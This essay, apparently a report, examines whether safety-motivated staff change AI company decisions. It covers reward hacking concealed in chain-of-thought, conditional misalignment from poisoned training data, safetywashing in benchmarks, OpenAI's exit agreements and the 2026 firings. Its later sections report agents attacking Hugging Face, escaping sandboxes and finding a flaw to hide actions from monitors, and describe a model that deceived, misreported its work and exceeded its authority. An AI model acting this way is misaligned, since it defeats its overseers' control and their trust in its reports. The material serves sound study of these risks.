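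Telling a model not to cheat takes less work but is less reliable. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models with instructions that ranged from asking for cheating to forbidding it. Forbidding it delayed and reduced the cheating, but all four models still learned to cheat. Their written reasoning often hid or disguised what they were doing. One model could still identify the tricks as cheating, yet described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating. A company that checked only the reasoning might conclude that the prohibition had worked.

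Other fixes can hide a much broader problem. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) tested three common remedies: mixing good examples with the bad ones, adding good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which presents the bad behaviour as acceptable during training so that the model doesn't learn to be bad in general.

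In one experiment, researchers trained GPT‑4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It also behaved well when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The researchers found the same pattern with insecure code. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4% of GPT‑4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When they asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the figure rose to 22.3%. Even training the model on 10,000 good examples afterwards didn't fully solve the problem. With inoculation prompting, instructions that resembled the original prompt could bring back the bad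 behaviour, even when they meant the opposite of that prompt.

Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and they think the remedies may still be worth using. Inoculation prompting worked better when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic has used it. But their results show how a product team could mistakenly believe it had removed a fault. The model passes the standard tests, and customers who use it in ordinary ways don't complain, because the fault appears only in settings that resemble the bad training data. To find it, someone has to keep testing after the first good result and guess which settings to try. They might do so because they care about safety or because a manager insists on the extra tests.

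The chain of thought makes such faults easier to find, but using it too freely may make it less informative. Korbak and colleagues note that if a company uses written reasoning to find and close loopholes over many rounds of training, it may gradually favour models whose reasoning reveals less.

### Testing whether safety is just capability

Companies often support safety claims with benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. If a safety score rises with general capability, customers who pay for better models will also pay for that kind of safety. But companies can also use the score for safetywashing, which means presenting capability gains as safety progress.

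Ren and colleagues measured this for language models, mainly using 26 chat models. They took the models' results on 12 tests of abilities such as reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. For each test, they subtracted the average score and divided by the standard deviation, so that tests on different scales would be comparable. They then combined the results into a single capability score for each model:

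capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's adjusted result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. Principal component analysis finds the weights that spread the models' scores out as much as possible while the squares of the weights add up to 1. The resulting score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models, so models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others.

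Finally, they compared the order of the models on this score with their order on each safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation. With n models and no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%. A figure of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

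| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
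| RMS calibration error | Being as confident as accuracy justifies | 20.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat the safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Models' scores on around half of the safety tests in the study mostly tracked their capability. These results partly support the commercial argument, since a company that makes its models more knowledgeable will probably also make them repeat fewer misconceptions. But the more capable models were also more sycophantic and had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The weapons result is almost inevitable, because greater knowledge of biology usually includes more knowledge of dangerous biology. The sycophancy result is a more serious problem for the commercial argument,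 because users may reward sycophancy.

The answer can depend on small choices about measurement. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always assigns its answers 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always assigns 90%. Confidence matches accuracy in both models, so both have a calibration error of zero. But another common measure, the Brier score, also penalises uncertainty. In its simplest form, it gives the first model 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, where lower is better. A company could therefore improve its Brier score just by training a more accurate model. In the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy.

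A high correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't prove that capability causes the safety gain. Rich companies tend to have both larger models and more safety staff, so capability and safety could rise together even if neither caused the other. A safety test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero, so a low correlation doesn't make a test good.

Ren and colleagues also suggest that people often classify research as safety work because of who did it. A paper from a safety team or a famous safety researcher gets the label by default, even if it would look like an ordinary capabilities paper with different authors and a new introduction. If they are right, a reputation for being motivated by safety can make safetywashing easier, whether or not the researchers are sincere.

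Later studies support the warning against relying on capability, but make it less clear what the safety tests measure. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and general capability. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses Ren and colleagues' data to compare safety tests that don't simply track capability. Apart from three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, many of these tests were only weakly correlated with one another. A company that improves one kind of safety may therefore not improve the others.

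Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that even safety tests with the same stated subject often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, agreed better with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues had already found that one half of BBQ, in which the text makes the right answer clear, mostly measured capability. BBQ's creators had meant that half only as a comparison. Yet Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new commercial models.

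Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could rely on a single safety score. They found that three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. With seven models, two kinds of safety seemed to trade off strongly, with a correlation of −0.64, but with all 18 the correlation was +0.02. This is a reason for some caution about Ren and colleagues' figures too, since 26 models is not a large sample and many came from the same few families.

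One of these benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what agents did and decide whether each was safe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model finds with how often it is right when it calls a record unsafe. A model that calls every record unsafe finds all the unsafe ones and scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that really are unsafe. In R-Judge, π is 52.7%, so the score is 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A customer who wanted to pay for safety and chose a monitor by its F1 score could end up with one that calls every record unsafe.

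## What did the disputes over employee agreements show?

Employees can often see, when customers can't, that their company is treating people unfairly or taking a risk it shouldn't. Claim (d) is that employees need a safety motive to object. The best-documented test of that claim was a 2024 dispute at OpenAI over a contract that had nothing to do with how its models behaved.

### The agreement

OpenAI asked people who left the company to sign a "general release" that included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong from late May 2024, reproduces the main clauses. Those who signed promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever", so they couldn't explain why they had gone quiet. They also accepted liability for any damages OpenAI might suffer if they broke the agreement.

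Departing employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the share-like units they had already earned. These units were a large part of most employees' pay and were often worth millions of dollars. OpenAI could also block people from selling their units, because it was a private company and staff could sell only when it arranged a sale. The post dates the lifelong promises to at least 2017. The threat to equity came later, because OpenAI was still purely a non-profit in 2017 and staff had no equity to lose.

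The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. Suppose a departing employee has $2 million of vested equity and thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI would take it if she refused to sign. Refusing would then cost her $200,000 on average. If she has no plans to criticise OpenAI, she seems to lose nothing by signing, so she will probably sign even if she puts the chance at 1%. Only someone who expects to have something to say has a reason to hesitate. She might expect this because she is concerned about safety, or for another reason, such as planning a memoir.

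### Kokotajlo and the reports in Vox

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later urged OpenAI to lead work on a standard for readable reasoning, left the company in April 2024 without signing the agreement. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth.

Safety was a large part of his reasons. Fortune (2024) reports his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready for what would follow. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish. Fortune spoke to him in August, when he was already well known as a critic. His refusal is better evidence of his motive than the interview, because he refused when he expected to lose the money.

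On 17 May, Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox, days after two leaders of OpenAI's work on controlling future systems had resigned. She wrote, in a passage that Willison quotes on his blog, that departing employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so, and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", and added that the company had been fixing its exit paperwork for about a month.

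Piper's second report, on 22 May, made the apology harder to believe. It drew on leaked documents that Altman and other senior executives had signed, Gizmodo reported. Business Insider describes one from April 2023, the incorporation papers of the holding company that handled staff equity, which Altman signed and which gave the company very wide powers over that equity. Executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove that Altman knew about the threat. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how involved he was, according to Fortune (2025). By then Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration supported Elon Musk in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

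Within a week of the first report, OpenAI wrote to former staff, promising not to cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also said it wouldn't enforce their promises not to criticise the company.

Several groups had a part in this, and they had quite different things at stake.

| Group | What they did | What they had at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff who signed | Some described the agreement publicly after OpenAI released them | Equity, legal liability, a reputation for keeping promises |
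| Kokotajlo | Refused to sign and said so | Most of his family's wealth |
| People who never had an agreement | Some said so when asked | Very little |
| Current employees | Complained inside the company after the first report | Their own equity |
| Vox and its sources | Published the terms, then the documents | Legal liability, for sources who had signed |
| Lawyers | Criticised the threat and doubted that OpenAI could enforce the agreement | Very little |
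| Regulators and senators | Took up the matter after OpenAI had changed its policy | Very little |

### What did the silence mean?

Once the terms were public, people began to wonder which former employees had kept quiet because of them. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people may have signed, but only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them from the terms. A particular concern was people who now tested or regulated AI. The post's original list included at least nine of them, among them Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Being on the list didn't mean that someone was known to have signed.

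The post asked everyone who was free of the agreement to say so. It called these statements canaries, after the "warrant canaries" that some internet companies publish. A company states that it has never received a secret order for its customers' data, and deletes the statement if it gets one. Readers can then guess that the company received an order without it saying so.

A commenter pointed out that the comparison is loose. Warrant canaries rely on the idea that the American government can forbid speech more easily than it can force someone to lie, while a private contract may be able to require either silence or a lie. The proposal for OpenAI was simpler because it relied on Alice's silence becoming more noticeable when Bob and Joe say they are free.

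How much the silence reveals depends on how many free people bother to speak. Let b be the share of former staff who are still bound, and r the share of free people who say they are free. The chance that a silent person is still bound is then

b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − r))

If b is 10% and only 1% of free people speak up, a silent person has a 10.1% chance of still being bound, so her silence is almost uninformative. The chance rises to 18% if half of them speak up and to 53% if 90% do. Five reports from about 500 people is close to the 1% case. However, four of the nine people the post had singled out soon cleared themselves, so the silence of the other five was somewhat more informative.

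Piper joined the discussion and said she was quite confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen former employees had told her so, and others had since confirmed it. Nobody had contacted her to say they were still bound. People who had left before 2019 didn't always get the email, but OpenAI released them if they asked. The exceptions were people whose agreements barred both sides from criticising each other, which she thought probably included Anthropic's leaders.

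Former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to say nothing. One man who left in 2017 realised that OpenAI had released him from his promise not to criticise it, but not from his promise to keep that promise secret, so he had to ask human resources for permission to say he was free. Jacob Hilton, whose 2022 account estimated why OpenAI's staff had joined, had also been under an agreement until shortly before. He said that most people don't want to be part of a public controversy, and many don't want to criticise a former employer anyway.

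The agreement's effect while it was in force was more disputed. According to the post, it forbade almost anything that might reduce OpenAI's value, which could include helping to regulate the company. Hilton thought this was wildly wrong. The clause bans interference with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers and investors, and he took it to mean that former employees mustn't poach them. He also argued that people who evaluate AI systems usually avoid criticising particular companies anyway, so as not to look partisan. But he called it highly inappropriate for OpenAI to have issued such agreements so widely, and thought they did more damage when the signer was well known and trusted.

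Another commenter imagined an evaluator called Alice, who could truthfully swear that her agreement had never influenced her work. Others would still be unwise to rely on her word, since she might lose money by being too critical. If Alice only owned OpenAI equity, she could declare it and let readers judge. But she had promised to conceal the agreement, so she couldn't fully disclose her conflict of interest.

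Beth Barnes's account is better evidence than either argument because she signed the agreement and then led research at METR, which evaluates OpenAI's models. She remembered assuming that the agreement couldn't possibly cover true and reasonable criticism. She was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI might take her equity, which she sold in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest. She wrote that the agreement probably had some effect on her because she wanted companies to trust her to keep her promises.

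Barnes has an interest in appearing independent, so her word isn't conclusive. But she also made the less flattering admission that she and many other researchers had felt unable to criticise AI companies honestly outside a small circle. She blamed this mainly on other pressures. Confidentiality agreements prevent people from mentioning anything they saw at work. Companies can also be less helpful to critics, or make life difficult for critics' friends who still work there. And many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

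If she is right, cancelling the non-disparagement agreements left most of the pressure in place. Kokotajlo's later statements fit this. In June 2024 he helped organise a public letter from current and former staff. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that his only specific complaint in the accompanying news story was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT‑4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. He had avoided the promise not to criticise OpenAI, but was still bound by the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined.

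### Anthropic's version

Weeks after the Vox reports, Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. He based this on private information that he couldn't share.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in July 2024 that the company had never tied such promises to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. Severance is extra money that a company offers departing employees, so anyone who refused these terms gave up a payment they hadn't yet earned. McCandlish said this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the promise against someone who raised safety concerns.

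McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic before his work on modular addition, replied that his own agreement had been very clear that he couldn't mention it. Anthropic had since released him from it.

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they worried about how it was building AI, yet their company had also used secret promises. Perhaps its lawyers copied a standard document and nobody with a safety motive read it closely. Having safety-motivated people in charge didn't prevent it. Anthropic began making changes two weeks after Piper's first report about OpenAI and before Habryka's post, so the publicity about a competitor probably prompted them.

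### Did it take a safety motive?

The terms at OpenAI could have stayed secret for years longer if everyone had signed. Kokotajlo is the only person the LessWrong post identifies as having received the agreement and refused it. Three others weren't bound by an agreement, but the post leaves unclear whether they had refused it or never received it. The secrecy clause made a refusal especially valuable, since only people who hadn't signed could describe the terms without breaking a promise. This suggests a safety motive was needed for the first costly refusal.

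However, many safety-motivated people signed, including Barnes and Hilton, who worked on alignment at OpenAI. Some who signed may not have noticed the clause, and others thought OpenAI would never use it against reasonable criticism. So a safety motive wasn't sufficient to make people refuse, and a single refusal can't show that it was necessary. A departing employee with no views about AI might have refused out of pride, or because she was already rich, but she would have had little reason to mention it on the AI safety forum where the post was collecting names.

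A safety motive can be a reason to sign an agreement as well as a reason to refuse. One frustrated commenter thought the people who signed had made a mistake even by their own standards, because if powerful AI is coming, it will either kill everyone or make everyone so well off that today's money hardly matters. Others replied that people have to live through the decades in between, and that someone who cares about safety may want the money so that she can donate it to safety work. Barnes had pledged to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity.

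The reversal depended much less on anybody's fear of AI. The lifelong promises had been in place for about seven years, but OpenAI dropped them within a week of Piper's first report. People were shocked that a company might take back pay its staff had already earned. A California employment lawyer told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual", a judgment that didn't depend on any opinion about AGI. People inside OpenAI described an uproar among current employees, who had just learned that their own equity was less secure than they had thought.

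If Hilton's estimate was roughly right, many of those employees probably had no safety motive. But nobody has published a record of who complained in May 2024 or what they said. Their pressure may have been decisive, since a company can withstand a week of bad press more easily than it can keep engineers who think it might take their savings. They also took less risk than Kokotajlo had, because they were objecting to something already public that the chief executive had called embarrassing.

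Concern about safety played some part in the journalism too. Piper had been writing about the danger of advanced AI since at least 2018, so she may have looked more closely at departures from OpenAI than another reporter would have. Most newspapers would still have published the story once they had the documents, and several quickly repeated her reporting.

No court had ruled on OpenAI's terms before the company withdrew them. Barnes later received advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable, and other lawyers doubted that a company could add such terms when somebody was already leaving. But these doubts could help only departing employees who knew about them, and OpenAI gave some people a week to sign, which isn't long to find a lawyer and explain a confidential document. In July 2024, two months after OpenAI began releasing people from the terms, whistleblowers asked the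 Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to investigate whether the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators.

Altman claimed that OpenAI had started fixing the paperwork about a month before the reports. If that is true, the work began in April, around the time Kokotajlo left, so his refusal to sign may have had some effect inside the company before any journalist was involved. But OpenAI hadn't told the people who had already signed, and it released them only after the reports.

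Piper's second report relied on other former employees and on leaked documents, so she might have obtained the terms without Kokotajlo, though perhaps later. Without any publicity, OpenAI probably would not have written to hundreds of former staff and given up its protection from criticism. The case therefore supports the view that fairness and publicity were the main reasons the policy changed. It gives weaker support to the view that somebody with a safety motive had to act first.

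One case can show that a safety-motivated person will sometimes give up a great deal for the freedom to speak, and that others with the same motive won't, but not how often either happens. It also provides little evidence about the harder version of claim (d), which concerns wrongs that only a worried person would notice, because anyone can recognise a threat to take back a colleague's pay.

### The dismissals of October 2026

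A dispute over the design of AI models came closer to that version. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The Wall Street Journal identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper warning that companies could lose the ability to read their models' reasoning, and Wang had co-written it. All three had recently posted about the risks of AI. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans.

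The Journal later published a detailed account, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That summer, Balesni had proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see. He says he discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI gave him permission to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Korbak was helping METR investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and had argued that METR needed more access. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

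On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt. A week later, the company called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

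Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's fullest statement, from 9 October. The company said the researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they had described. It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It also told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

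The researchers deny passing confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak says OpenAI told him he had used unsanctioned channels to talk to a third party. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* quotes his reply that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem, so it's unclear what the problem was.

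Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has published neither the policy nor the evidence, and says it keeps such matters private. An employer can have good reasons for secrecy, including fairness to the people it has fired, but secrecy also makes a false accusation hard to disprove. In the commentary *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi observes that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. That record includes firing two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking, which Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of the two fired, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says the real reason was a memo about poor security that he had sent to the board. OpenAI's record makes the researchers' account more plausible, but it isn't evidence about what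 was on their phones.

Few people without a safety motive would have made the three researchers' complaint. No law required OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable, and a customer who gets working code has little reason to care how the model arrived at it. The researchers had studied the problem for years and thought that losing this form of oversight could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI's research leaders publicly agreed with them that the whole industry needed to commit to preserving it. But thinking about the problem was also the researchers' job, so professional duty could explain some of what they did.

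The three researchers' dismissal is in one respect weaker evidence about motive than Kokotajlo's refusal, because he knew what he stood to lose before he decided, while they may not have expected to lose their jobs. A post by Korbak three weeks before the news broke suggests that he thought criticism was safe. He wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

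The case also exposed a gap in the reforms of 2024. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post had said that contracts should stop people from spreading discoveries that make AI more capable, but shouldn't stop them from criticising AI companies. That rule is sensible when the criticism doesn't involve such discoveries, but with a design like Astra's, the same facts can be both a trade secret and the substance of the criticism, because it is hard to explain why a design is dangerous without describing it. Anthropic has the same difficulty. In October 2026 it gave METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, but excluded information about model architectures because of the risk of leaks.

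In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety groups. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they worried the company's public handling of the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues had told him this. OpenAI later announced that it had let researchers from METR and Redwood assess its safety systems in a pilot project, so it hadn't stopped working with outsiders. However, METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share.

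Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers and promised to demand an explanation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. In November, California sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks by its agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company put growth ahead of safety, and it quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about an irreversible loss of control. The state's lawyers could use that warning only because employees made it publicly. If the dismissals discourage others from voicing their concerns, regulators will have less evidence.

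## Do safety-motivated staff change what AI companies decide?

Employees' warnings may help a state's lawyers, but staff can also change a company's decisions before a case reaches court. Claim (c) is that a company will act on safety findings when doing so would hurt its business only if the people in charge want to prevent harm. Assessing the influence of safety staff also requires knowing who argued for each decision, and companies rarely publish that.

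| Decision | What set it off | Safety staff's part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises 20% of its computing power to research on controlling future systems (July 2023) | Plans for a new research team | Two of them led the team, but other managers allocated the chips |
| OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, then takes him back (November 2023) | The directors' distrust of Altman, then a staff revolt | One of the team's leaders voted for the dismissal, then joined the revolt |
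| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February 2026) | Competition | Leaders with a long record of concern made the change |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (August 2026) | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Some helped investigate the attack |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days (September 2026) | A research model reached the internet | Unclear |
| OpenAI shelves GPT‑6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Poor results on alignment tests | The head of safety systems explained the decision |

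### The promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to it. Product teams and capabilities researchers wanted the same chips, so keeping this promise would have left them with less computing power.

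Half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Fortune (2024) that the company never kept its promise to give the team 20% of its computing power. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips, even though the team's total budget never came close to 20%. Quartz, relaying the same reporting, names Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, among the leaders involved. One person said the team had to give up its more ambitious research as a result.

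OpenAI also hadn't made clear what it was promising. One source didn't know whether the team should get 20% each year for four years or 5% each year. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 300 a year later. The team would then get 20 units (6.7% of the new total) on the more generous reading, or 5 units (1.7%) on the other. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation, which found that the team received only 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power. If the total grew as fast as in this example, even that share could satisfy the less generous reading, though the team evidently expected more.

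In the summer of 2024, after the team had broken up, OpenAI told US senators that the 20% had always been for safety work across the whole company and that it was still honoring the commitment. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, where the new team and the 20% appeared in the same sentence. Safety work across the company could also include filters and monitoring that a product needs anyway, so outsiders can't tell whether the commitment has led OpenAI to devote more to safety than it otherwise would have.

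Sutskever and Leike had enough influence to get OpenAI to publicly promise them chips, but not to make it keep the promise. The promise was useful to OpenAI because it could attract researchers who cared about safety, and the company didn't have to give anything up until they asked for the chips. The managers who refused may have cared about safety too, and still chosen to give the chips to a product due next month rather than to research that may take years.

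### The board crisis

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. The board gave no details. Sutskever was one of the four directors behind the decision, and two of the others, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Leike publicly called on the board to resign. Altman returned within a week, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

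The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's board fired Altman over safety, though many people remember the episode as a fight between safety and commerce that commerce won. A law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI's new board attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety may have been one reason the directors stopped trusting him.

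The employees' letter is weak evidence of their motives. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman. But a safety-motivated employee could also have signed because they thought the board was reckless to dismiss him without explaining why. Leike would have lost his team if OpenAI had shut down.

The letter is better evidence of what gives staff power. Nearly everyone signed it, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the board could meet their demands immediately. The Superalignment team had none of these advantages when it asked for chips. If 30 researchers leave a company of 770, it loses 4% of its staff and can keep selling its products. Employees' influence may therefore depend more on how much damage they would do by leaving than on how strongly they feel.

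### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards weren't good enough. It dropped this promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Lack of power can't explain this change, because safety-motivated people founded Anthropic and still run it.

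Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors carried on. This can be a safety argument as well as a commercial one. Suppose a careful company and its competitor are equally likely to build the first really dangerous system, and the chance of disaster is 5% if the careful company builds it. By pausing, the careful company could reduce its own figure to 2%, but the competitor's chance of getting there first would rise from 50% to 90%. If the competitor's system has an 8% chance of causing a disaster, the overall risks are

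without a pause: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 8% = 6.5%

with a pause: 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 8% = 7.4%

so the pause makes a disaster more likely. If the competitor's figure is also 5%, the pause reduces the overall risk from 5% to 4.7%. With these invented numbers, pausing does harm whenever the competitor's figure is above 5.75%, so the careful company only has to think its competitor slightly more dangerous than itself. That is an easy thing for any company to believe, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they believed it.

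The exception for a significant lead also means that Anthropic would pause mainly when it could do so without falling behind. A company six months ahead can stop for three months and still be first. The policy may be wise, but it shows that leaders with a safety motive can give up a commitment that might set their company back and sincerely believe that doing so is safer. It is unclear how Anthropic's safety researchers divided over the change.

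### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had also promised to stop in some circumstances. The 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, says that if a model reaches the "Critical" level of dangerous capability, the company will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused twice in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, a pause it announced in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes Altman as saying that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". He said getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum, but that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon. The 20% in the headline happens to match the figure OpenAI promised in 2023, but this compute was for monitoring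 its own models rather than studying how to control future ones.

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, barred internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some of the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

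The repairs may have been incomplete. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research had found other flaws in a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

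A company concerned only with money might also have paused training. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them could complain to a regulator or sue. These pauses are therefore much better evidence that serious incidents can stop training than that safety-motivated staff can.

The staff had some part in what followed the July attack. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter by the dismissed researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that Balesni worked on the investigation, as did Korbak, who was helping METR. But the letter doesn't credit them with the decision to pause.

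### The shelved model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT‑6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model because of its results on alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to exceed its authority without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

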